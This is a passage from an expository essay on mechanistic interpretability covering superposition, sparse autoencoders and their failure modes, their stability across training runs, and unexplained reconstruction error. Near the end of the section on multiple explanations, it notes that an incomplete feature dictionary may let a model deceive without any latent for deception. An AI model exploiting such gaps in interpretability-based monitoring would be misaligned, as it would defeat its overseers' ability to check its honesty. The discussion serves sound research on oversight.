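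These results all assume that we already know or can choose the feature directions. In a trained language model, several sets of directions might fit the activations equally well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that this ambiguity is limited when features are sparse, occur in enough different combinations, and have well-behaved directions. Any other set that fits the activations must then either be larger without giving shorter descriptions, or need at least twice as many active features to describe some inputs.

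### Toy models of superposition

Researchers had suspected superposition for some time before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it clearly in trained networks. Its synthetic features were zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network was trained to compress these values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them using the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of feature values, W the weights and b the biases.

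In one experiment, the network had 20 features of decreasing importance and only five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and did not store the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as in h = f₁ − f₂. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five, however sparse the features were.

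Elhage and colleagues explained this as a balance between two effects. Storing another feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference to others. Without a ReLU, the interference always adds at least as much error as storing the feature removes. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns it into zero. As features become sparser, inputs with several active features become rarer, and it becomes worthwhile for features to share a dimension. In the smallest models, the best arrangement switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in a dimension shared with another.

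The features also formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. For directions of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared dot products with all features, including itself. A feature in the 120-degree arrangement occupies 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3, of a dimension. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values such as 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles), 3/4 (tetrahedra) and 2/5 (pentagons). They suspected that this was partly a quirk of their model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

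According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues later proved that the fractions can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues also found that, in a simplified model, sharing can be beneficial only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much a variable's spread comes from rare, extreme values. A feature that is on 1% of the time has a kurtosis of about 98.

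### When overlap is useful

The early toy models mostly used independent features, for which interference is just noise, but real features often occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained similar networks to compress lists of which words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The networks gave similar directions to words that tend to occur together, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When projected onto their two main dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, as other researchers had found in language models.

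This arrangement was strongest in networks that had very few dimensions or whose training penalised large weights. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference.

These results complicate any attempt to explain a layer by separating each feature from its neighbours. An analyst who treated all overlap as noise would remove part of what the network uses to reconstruct "Christmas". The overlap still follows from the weights and the statistics of the text, but describing each direction separately would leave it out. The overlap helps only when words appear in their usual combinations, and unusual combinations cause other problems.

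The circles and clusters suggest that language models use superposition too, and the way their errors shrink with width is some further evidence. In one toy model with strong superposition, the error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the layer's width. Shi and colleagues report a similar trend in openly available language models, whose errors fall roughly as 1/m^0.91. But that comparison treats each token as one feature and covers only the models' final step, so it doesn't show that superposition causes the trend throughout the network.

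### Computing in superposition

A network stores features and computes later ones from them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. This normally takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the inputs were sparse, the trained network shared neurons between features and used some neurons to cancel the unwanted effects of others. A list of what each neuron does would not show this computation directly, because the output for one feature depends on several neurons that also work on other features.

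In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied how far such sharing can go. Their main example is the AND of two features, which is on only when both features are. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). To compute many ANDs with fewer neurons, Adler and Shavit assign each AND a random group of neurons and send both of its inputs to every neuron in that group. The groups overlap, so a neuron may also receive inputs meant for other ANDs. But averaging over the group dilutes these stray signals, and a threshold then removes them.

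Adler and Shavit's lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any list of n ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights. The same n ANDs can appear in n! orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(n!) bits. For a million ANDs, this is about 18 million bits, which would require about 4,300 neurons if the network were a single square table of weights with one bit each. In general, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(n log n), and their own construction comes close to this limit. Storing the answers takes far fewer neurons, since the number needed grows only with log n if few answers are on at once.

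The bound applies to a design that must handle every such list, but a network built for one task can be smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the ANDs of all pairs of features with far fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's formula would suggest. The two results are consistent because "all pairs" is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs someone chose. Adler and Shavit's construction also needs a much larger network when many features are active at once, and its inputs are either on or off, unlike those of a real language model.

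Hänni and colleagues also found that a wide enough layer makes every pairwise AND readable even with random weights. A probe that finds "Paris and winter" in a layer might therefore be detecting something no later part of the network uses.

### Whether compressed computation is an example

It is hard to show that a trained network computes in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the early toy models are poor evidence because they focus on storage and involve little computation. Braun and colleagues provided a more promising case by training a network that appeared to compute ReLU for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons.

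The baseline was a simple strategy that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the strategy averages 1/12, or about 0.083, over all 100. The trained network had a lower average error when the inputs were sparse.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident in the design. The network also carried its inputs past the neurons through a fixed random table, which mixed them slightly. They showed that the task was equivalent to producing ReLU(x) + Mx, where M describes this unintended mixing. The neurons could therefore reduce the error by fitting Mx as well as by computing more ReLUs.

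The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, and also when they took a network trained with mixing and trained it further without any. More mixing gave a larger advantage, up to a point. The neurons' weights lined up mainly with the 50 strongest patterns in M. Weights they built from M alone reproduced only part of the advantage, so they haven't fully explained how the network works. But they have strong evidence that the low error didn't come from computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

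In a follow-up study that Shi and colleagues review, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a better example by changing how training measures error. With no mixing and the usual squared error, the network again computed only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100. Each function used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved one function's pattern of activity to the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the other function in every pair they tested. The outputs were only about 81% as large as they should have been, but the network was sharing neurons between computations, and researchers could work out how.

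### Connections that are only interference

Even a complete list of features wouldn't make the weights easy to read. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that if two layers store features in superposition, the connections between those features overlap as well. The three-feature layer, for example, is meant to pass each feature through unchanged, so ideally each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. The actual weights between different features are −1/2. These weights affect the result when two features are active, but they serve no purpose.

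Useful and useless connections can be equally strong, so ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. Olah and colleagues suggest two better ways to tell them apart. The first is to remove each connection and see whether the network's error rises. The second is to work out what the weights would be if the features didn't have to share dimensions. Both would take a great deal of computation. Between two layers with ten million features each, there would be 10¹⁴ possible connections to test.

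Olah and colleagues present these as preliminary results that deserve low confidence. They also think interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model, rather than its behaviour on one input at a time. The obstacle is still descriptive, since anyone with the features and the weights could calculate every connection and test it. But whether a connection is useful depends on the data and the measure of error, which the weights don't contain, so both have to go on the list of parts before anyone can separate the useful connections from the rest.

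## Finding features without human labels

Nobody has a list of the feature directions in a trained language model. Researchers can name a concept and look for it, or they can use a program to generate candidate features and then work out what each one means. Looking for a named concept tends to be more reliable, but it can't find a feature that nobody has thought of.

### Starting from a named concept

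To build a probe for "this text is in French", a researcher collects activations from French and non-French texts and labels each one. Training then finds a direction v and a constant c for which v · h + c is positive when the activation h comes from French text and negative otherwise.

Probes do well when people know what to look for. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a network trained on lists of chess moves, where the correct value of every board property can be determined. On a scale from 0 to 1, linear probes scored 0.98 at identifying these properties, while the best sparse autoencoders, which were trained without labels, scored 0.48.

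However, a good score doesn't prove that the network learned the property. In the same study, probes on a network with *random* weights scored 0.89 for whether a player may still castle (a special move of the king). The right to castle correlates with the number of moves played, and even an untrained network preserves that information.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy activations, and its only training data are the activations themselves. It has four parts:

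1. **Encoder.** Each latent i computes a value zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ), where the direction uᵢ and the bias bᵢ are learned.
2. **Sparsity rule.** Only a few latents should be active (above zero) at once. Some designs penalise the total of the latents' values. Another, called TopK, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
3. **Decoder.** Each latent also has a decoder direction Dᵢ. The rebuilt activation is ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + c, where c is a learned constant.
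4. **Loss.** Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁‖D₁‖ + z₂‖D₂‖ + …), which is the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters. The lengths ‖Dᵢ‖ are there so that training can't dodge the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions.

An autoencoder can have a nonzero loss even when it has found the correct feature directions. For example, in the layer that stores three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, an autoencoder could use the three correct directions in both its encoder and decoder, with no biases and λ = 0.1. If only one feature is active, the encoder recovers its value exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, which is 0.2 for a value of 2. If the first two features both have value 1, the encoder gives each a value of 0.5. The decoder then returns half the activation, so the squared error is 0.25 and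 the penalty is 0.1, for a total loss of 0.35.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Most latents were not copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

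### Labelling a latent

Each latent is initially identified only by a number. Nobody can read through example texts for 34 million latents, so language models now write most labels.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received only the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score about 0.5.

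Testing by prediction is better than reading examples, because people find patterns very easily. Shi and colleagues give the figures from the experiment on BERT in which people gave one direction several meanings. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a coordinate of BERT's activations, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So the sentences that most activate a direction usually resemble each other, whether or not the network uses that direction.

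A label can also fit the texts that activate a latent but fit other texts that don't activate it. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted each of four labels, and the texts with the strongest activations fitted very well. They had much more trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds to text that fits its label.

### Six levels of claim

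Shi and colleagues' scale of claims about features has six levels:

| Level | What someone claims |
|---|---|
| 1. Encoded | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than one could without it |
| 2. Accessible | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a chosen accuracy |
| 3. Identified | Researchers have recovered the feature's own direction |
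| 4. Substitutable | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| 5. Causal | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the supposed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistically faithful | The account correctly predicts the effects of changes it was never fitted to, inside the network as well as in its output |

Evidence about a latent can support a low level and not a higher one. For example, one of Templeton and colleagues' latents responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. This is good evidence that the model encodes errors in code. As Templeton and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the latent affects behaviour, so they tested that in a different experiment. When they set the latent to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model predicted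 an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

These edits support a causal claim for the prompts tested. They don't reach the sixth level, which would require explaining how the model detects the bug and how later layers use that information.

Knowing a feature's direction doesn't guarantee control over it either. In one toy experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a well-trained dictionary contained nearly the right direction for 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent never activated when the feature was present. Switching off those latents to control the two features would have changed nothing. In a degraded dictionary, up to 17 of the 22 features had inactive latents in this way.

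### No labels, but many assumptions

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, the data alone can't show which features are the real ones. A representation is "disentangled" if each learned variable tracks one underlying factor, such as the colour or the angle of an object in a picture.

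Suppose that two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new variables:

t₁ = 0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂
t₂ = −0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂

t₁ and t₂ each mix both factors, but like the original factors, they are independent and follow the standard bell curve. A model built on the mixtures can therefore produce the same data as a model built on the real factors, and no amount of data is enough to distinguish the two models. The theorem extends this to independent factors with any continuous distribution, because one can reshape each factor into a bell curve, rotate the factors together, and then undo the reshaping. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

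Unsupervised learning can still work under the theorem, but only if its answer comes partly from assumptions. For a sparse autoencoder, the main assumption is sparsity. Suppose that two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are rarely active together. Nonzero activations then lie mostly on the two axes, whereas activations that followed a bell curve would have no preferred axes. The true dictionary describes the activation (1, 0) with a single value of 1. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two values of size 0.71, for a total of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the true dictionary.

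Shi and colleagues list five things that sparse dictionary learning takes for granted:

- Features are linear directions.
- Each feature needs only one direction.
- Few features are active at once.
- A feature can be found within a single layer.
- The data single out one dictionary.

The researcher also chooses the number of latents and how many may be active. If an assumption is false, the autoencoder still returns a dictionary, and nothing in the output shows that there is a problem. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of some simple settings in which even the best possible autoencoder recovered the true features only if their sparsity met strict conditions.

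### Splitting, absorption and hedging

**Splitting** happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In an early example, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. The narrower latents might be features of the model, but the loss can favour splitting even when there are no more features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the data came from two clusters, so there were only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of penalties.

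**Absorption** makes a general latent inactive on some inputs that contain its feature. Suppose w₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ is the direction for "is the word *short*", both with length 1 and at right angles. The second feature is never active without the first. On the word "short", the activation is w₁ + w₂, and a dictionary with one latent per feature describes it with two latents of value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the second latent could use w₁ + w₂ as its decoder direction, and the first could be inactive whenever the word is "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ.

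The same thing happens in real models. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, researchers found a latent for words starting with S that did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. Removing the word's latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, and no other latent had nearly as much effect. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that wider and sparser dictionaries show more absorption. A label such as "words starting with S" would probably pass a test on random texts, since few of them would contain the words the latent misses.

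**Hedging** is the opposite problem, caused by having too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies an autoencoder with one latent and two features. The first feature could be "mentions an animal" and the second "mentions a cat". The first is active alone on 30% of inputs, both on 10%, and neither on the rest. If the latent points along the animal direction, it rebuilds everything except the cat part, so the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the cat direction lowers the error to 0.07. The best latent therefore mixes the two features, with a weight of about 0.96 on animal and 0.29 on cat. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example.

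To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had contained pieces of the missing features, they should change along the directions of the new latents, and they did so more than chance would explain. The effect shrank as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it appeared in every dictionary tested.

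Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. The Matryoshka autoencoder trains small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which in one comparison cut absorption of first letters from 0.49 to 0.05. Chanin and colleagues found that this design hedges more, because the small groups are in effect narrow dictionaries.

Shi and colleagues caution that a mixed latent isn't always a mistake. Networks sometimes give overlapping directions to features that occur together, like "December" and "Christmas" in the compressed word lists. In that case, a dictionary that merges the features might describe the network better than one that separates them.

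### Whether two training runs agree

If the data determined a single dictionary, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn it regardless of their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with its best match in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They found that 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared in the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

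Some of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91, but its nearest match in the other dictionary seemed to be about punctuation. When dictionaries were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Other experiments found much more agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports training two dictionaries of 3,072 latents and finding a close match for 94% of the latents in the first. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports training runs that were robust across two seeds. Dictionary size and autoencoder design probably explain much of the difference. Paulo and Belrose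 found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and that autoencoders with a penalty on total activity agree more than TopK ones. The percentages also depend on a fairly generous threshold, since two latents can count as shared even if they differ by 45 degrees.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what the unstable latents contain. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many latents returned in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. Removing unstable ones barely harmed either, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their being active less often.

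The unstable latents changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues compare this to choosing different axes for the same space, and they reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. This is probably the best reply to Paulo and Belrose's result, since two dictionaries can differ in their individual latents while containing much the same information. The labels are still unreliable, though, because a description of an unstable latent may not fit any latent in the next run.

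*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that dictionaries can perform well without having reproducible features.

### Whether dictionaries contain basic units

Changing the size of the dictionary raises a different problem. Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find *canonical* units, which they define as unique (there is only one set of them), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none can be divided further).

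Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding latents from a larger one. Some of these latents had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, and adding them usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 latents had nothing like it.

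"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder described 49,152 latents using 2,304 "meta-latents", about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

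The sparsity rule explains why such compound latents appear. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary gives a sparser description, but none of its latents represents blue alone.

The evidence against completeness is fairly strong, but the evidence against atomicity is weaker. The meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, and Leask and colleagues didn't check whether GPT-2 itself uses the meta-latents. They advise trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

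### Dictionaries that hardly learned

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether researchers can tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four designs of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. The reconstruction score, which measures the variation accounted for, therefore didn't show how many features the autoencoders had missed. The failure isn't inevitable, since TopK found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

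They then compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions that could learn only part of what they normally learn. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. Another could move them, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The headline results were:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
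| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers cast doubt on the tests, since a dictionary can evidently pass them without learning much about its directions. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

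But the restricted dictionaries were less random than they sound. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so a similarity of 0.6 reflects a lot of learning. The encoder could also learn freely. Dictionaries with completely fixed decoders did worse on some tests, rebuilding only 58% of the variation. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment on a specific language task in which fixed random directions gave much poorer control over the model than trained ones.

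Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. That seems right. In terms of the six levels, people have been using evidence for accessibility and substitution to support claims about identification.

### Several explanations of one network

The same problem affects explanations of whole computations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. More than one algorithm fitted,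 and one algorithm could fit in several places.

On a popular definition, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. The definition doesn't require this map to be linear, though researchers usually do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network implements every algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also found a perfect match between an algorithm for a simple language task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

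Different inputs normally produce different activations, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and returns whatever value the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that people attribute to the network.

### Whether a choice of descriptions is an explanatory gap

Someone might argue that the case for a merely descriptive gap assumed that the activations, and the effects of changing them, determine which features a network has. On this argument, if several sets of features fit this evidence equally well, the components don't determine which one the network has, so even Broad's archangel couldn't say what its features are.

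In the layer with three features in a plane, if each feature is either on or off, the activation can only be zero or one of the six corners of a hexagon. Three corners correspond to single features and three to pairs. Three features that can be on together reconstruct every activation perfectly, but so do six features, one per corner, of which at most one is on at a time.

Besides the list of corners, the archangel can use how often each corner occurs and how later layers respond to it. Suppose that each of the three features is on 10% of the time, independently of the others. Each single-feature corner then occurs on 8.1% of inputs and each pair on 0.9%. The three-feature description predicts all these frequencies from one number, whereas the six-feature description doesn't explain them. If the later layers respond to the first feature in the same way whether or not another feature is on,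 the network is using three features. If a neuron in those layers responds only to a certain pair, then that pair is a feature too.

More evidence won't settle every case. If two remaining explanations disagree about the effect of some possible change to the network, the archangel can make the change and see which is wrong. If they agree about every possible change, it's hard to see what fact about the network either could be missing. They are then like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which describe the same temperatures on different scales. Having more than one such description doesn't create an explanatory gap, which would require something that no description explains.

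Sutter and colleagues' result shows that even absurd explanations pass when the maps are unrestricted, so a critic could object that this is too easy. But we have a reason to restrict the maps, because the network's next layer can apply only certain operations to an activation and so can't use a variable that takes an enormous lookup table to read. Researchers haven't agreed on exactly which maps to allow, and some choices will be partly conventional.

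The original premise therefore needs a small qualification, because a network's components determine which descriptions of its features are accurate but may not determine a unique list of features. Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest, on practical grounds, treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as an inventory of what the model really uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations may not need to be unique if they let people predict and control the network.

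An incomplete dictionary of features is fine for many purposes, but not for the most ambitious one, which is checking that a model will never lie. Some researchers had hoped to do this by listing every feature of the model. That plan could work even if there were several equally good lists, as long as each was complete. But if a dictionary is incomplete, the model may deceive even though the dictionary has no latent for deception, and training with a different random seed might have found one.

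## What current decompositions leave unexplained

No sparse autoencoder reconstructs a language model's activations perfectly. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction is the reconstruction error, which researchers often call "dark matter". Anyone can compute this error exactly, but nobody knows what most of it represents. It is a natural place to look for an explanatory gap because it is what a leading method for finding features fails to capture.

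### What a reconstruction score measures

The usual measure of what a decomposition misses is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. According to Shi and colleagues, each of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

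Variance measures how much an activation changes, which may have little to do with how much those changes matter to the network. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is randomly 10 or −10, the second is randomly 1 or −1, and the next layer uses only the second. A dictionary that rebuilds only the first coordinate explains about 99% of the variance but loses everything the next layer uses.

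Something similar happens in real models. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. They built the first part from directions that strongly affect the model's choice of words, and it accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the corresponding part of another concept's representation, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remaining part instead.

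Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how much worse it predicts text. They compare this with how much worse it predicts text when the activation is removed, and the result depends on how they remove it. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction, and rises to 12.0 with the activation set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers 98% of the loss. If researchers instead replace the activation with its average and the error rises only to 4.0, the same reconstruction recovers 90%.

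### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2024, revised 2025), Engels, Smith and Tegmark looked for patterns in the error itself. They studied 329 publicly available autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 (in two sizes) and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 texts, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest.

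The first regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation and explained 70% to 95% of the variation. Simpler predictors, such as which token the model was processing, did much worse except in the first few layers.

Missing features could explain why a linear formula can predict the squared length of a dictionary's error. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features whose directions are at right angles to each other and to everything else. When active, the first always has strength 3 and the second strength 2. The squared length of the error is 9, 4 or 13, depending on whether the first, the second or both are active. A linear formula that adds 3 times the first feature's strength to 2 times the second's gives the same numbers. The match is less exact if the strengths vary or the directions overlap.

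The second regression predicted the whole error vector, and its score ranged from 15% to 72%. The score was lower for autoencoders with more latents and for those that allowed more latents to be active at once. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half the error, but Shi and colleagues point out that the score is an average over coordinates, which may not equal the share of the total error that was predicted.

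The reconstructions for Gemma were about 10% too short, a known fault, but the regression predicted more than this shortfall. If it had predicted only the shortfall, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

### Why larger dictionaries leave some error untouched

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the regression predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. A dictionary can have nonlinear error even if no feature is missing. For example, the autoencoder for three features in a plane had the correct directions and rebuilt each feature perfectly on its own, but returned only half the activation when two were present together. A linear formula that predicts zero error for each feature separately must also predict zero error for their sum, so it can't account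 for this error.

Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes that each had about 60 active latents per token. Larger dictionaries had less linear error, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. This was true even for individual tokens, and large dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly.

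To explain this, they divide the error into three sources:

- **Absent features**, which the dictionary has not learned.
- **Dense structure**, which is too spread out for a few active latents to capture.
- **Introduced error**, which the autoencoder creates by getting the directions or values of its latents slightly wrong.

Adding latents reduces the error from absent features, but not the error the autoencoder introduces. Absent features should be fairly easy to predict linearly, whereas introduced error should not be, because the autoencoder is itself nonlinear. If the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, that would explain why adding latents doesn't remove it. Allowing more latents to be active at once did reduce the nonlinear error.

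For one layer of the larger Gemma model, Shi and colleagues report the fitted curve for the fraction of variance unexplained by a dictionary with n latents:

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for a million. Halving the part that shrinks takes about nine times as many latents, and the total never falls below 18.6%. This floor is higher than the nonlinear error, so Engels and colleagues expect even the largest dictionaries to leave some linear error. But nobody has trained a dictionary large enough to reach the floor. Shi and colleagues caution that the floor is extrapolated from the measured sizes and isn't a proven limit on every method.

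### What the remainder might be

If the remainder consists of features not yet learned, larger or more specialised dictionaries should reduce it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this for the linear error. It compares general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma 2 with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialised autoencoders had a smaller error on clinical text, and less of that error was linearly predictable.

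Missing features seem to explain less of the nonlinear error than of the linear error. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each kind of error, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single original dictionary. We would expect a much larger difference if one kind of error were made of features and the other contained none.

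Dense structure would explain why the error seems to level off. Sixty fixed directions can cover only 1.5% of noise spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions. An autoencoder can use a different 60 latents for each input, but enlarging its dictionary reduces the error on such noise only slowly. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Gao and colleagues in which the fitted curves imply that doubling the number of latents reduces the error by about 16% on activations from GPT-2 but only about 3% on random noise. The test shows that autoencoders would reconstruct dense structure poorly, but not that language models contain much of it.

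To test whether their method could detect dense structure, Engels and colleagues used an autoencoder's reconstructions as artificial activations, whose features they knew. They added random noise to these activations to imitate dense structure, and to the autoencoder's output to imitate introduced error. The method's estimates correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. However, the method didn't work on artificial activations built from random directions, so its accuracy on real models depends on how closely their activations resemble an autoencoder's output.

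Features with several dimensions are another possible cause of the error. An autoencoder can only approximate a circle of weekdays, for example, with separate latents for different parts of the circle. If such features are the cause, the error should fall gradually as latents cover the shape more finely. Shi and colleagues note that a curved shape doesn't by itself imply an error that never goes away. Engels and colleagues' experiments don't measure how much of the error such features cause.

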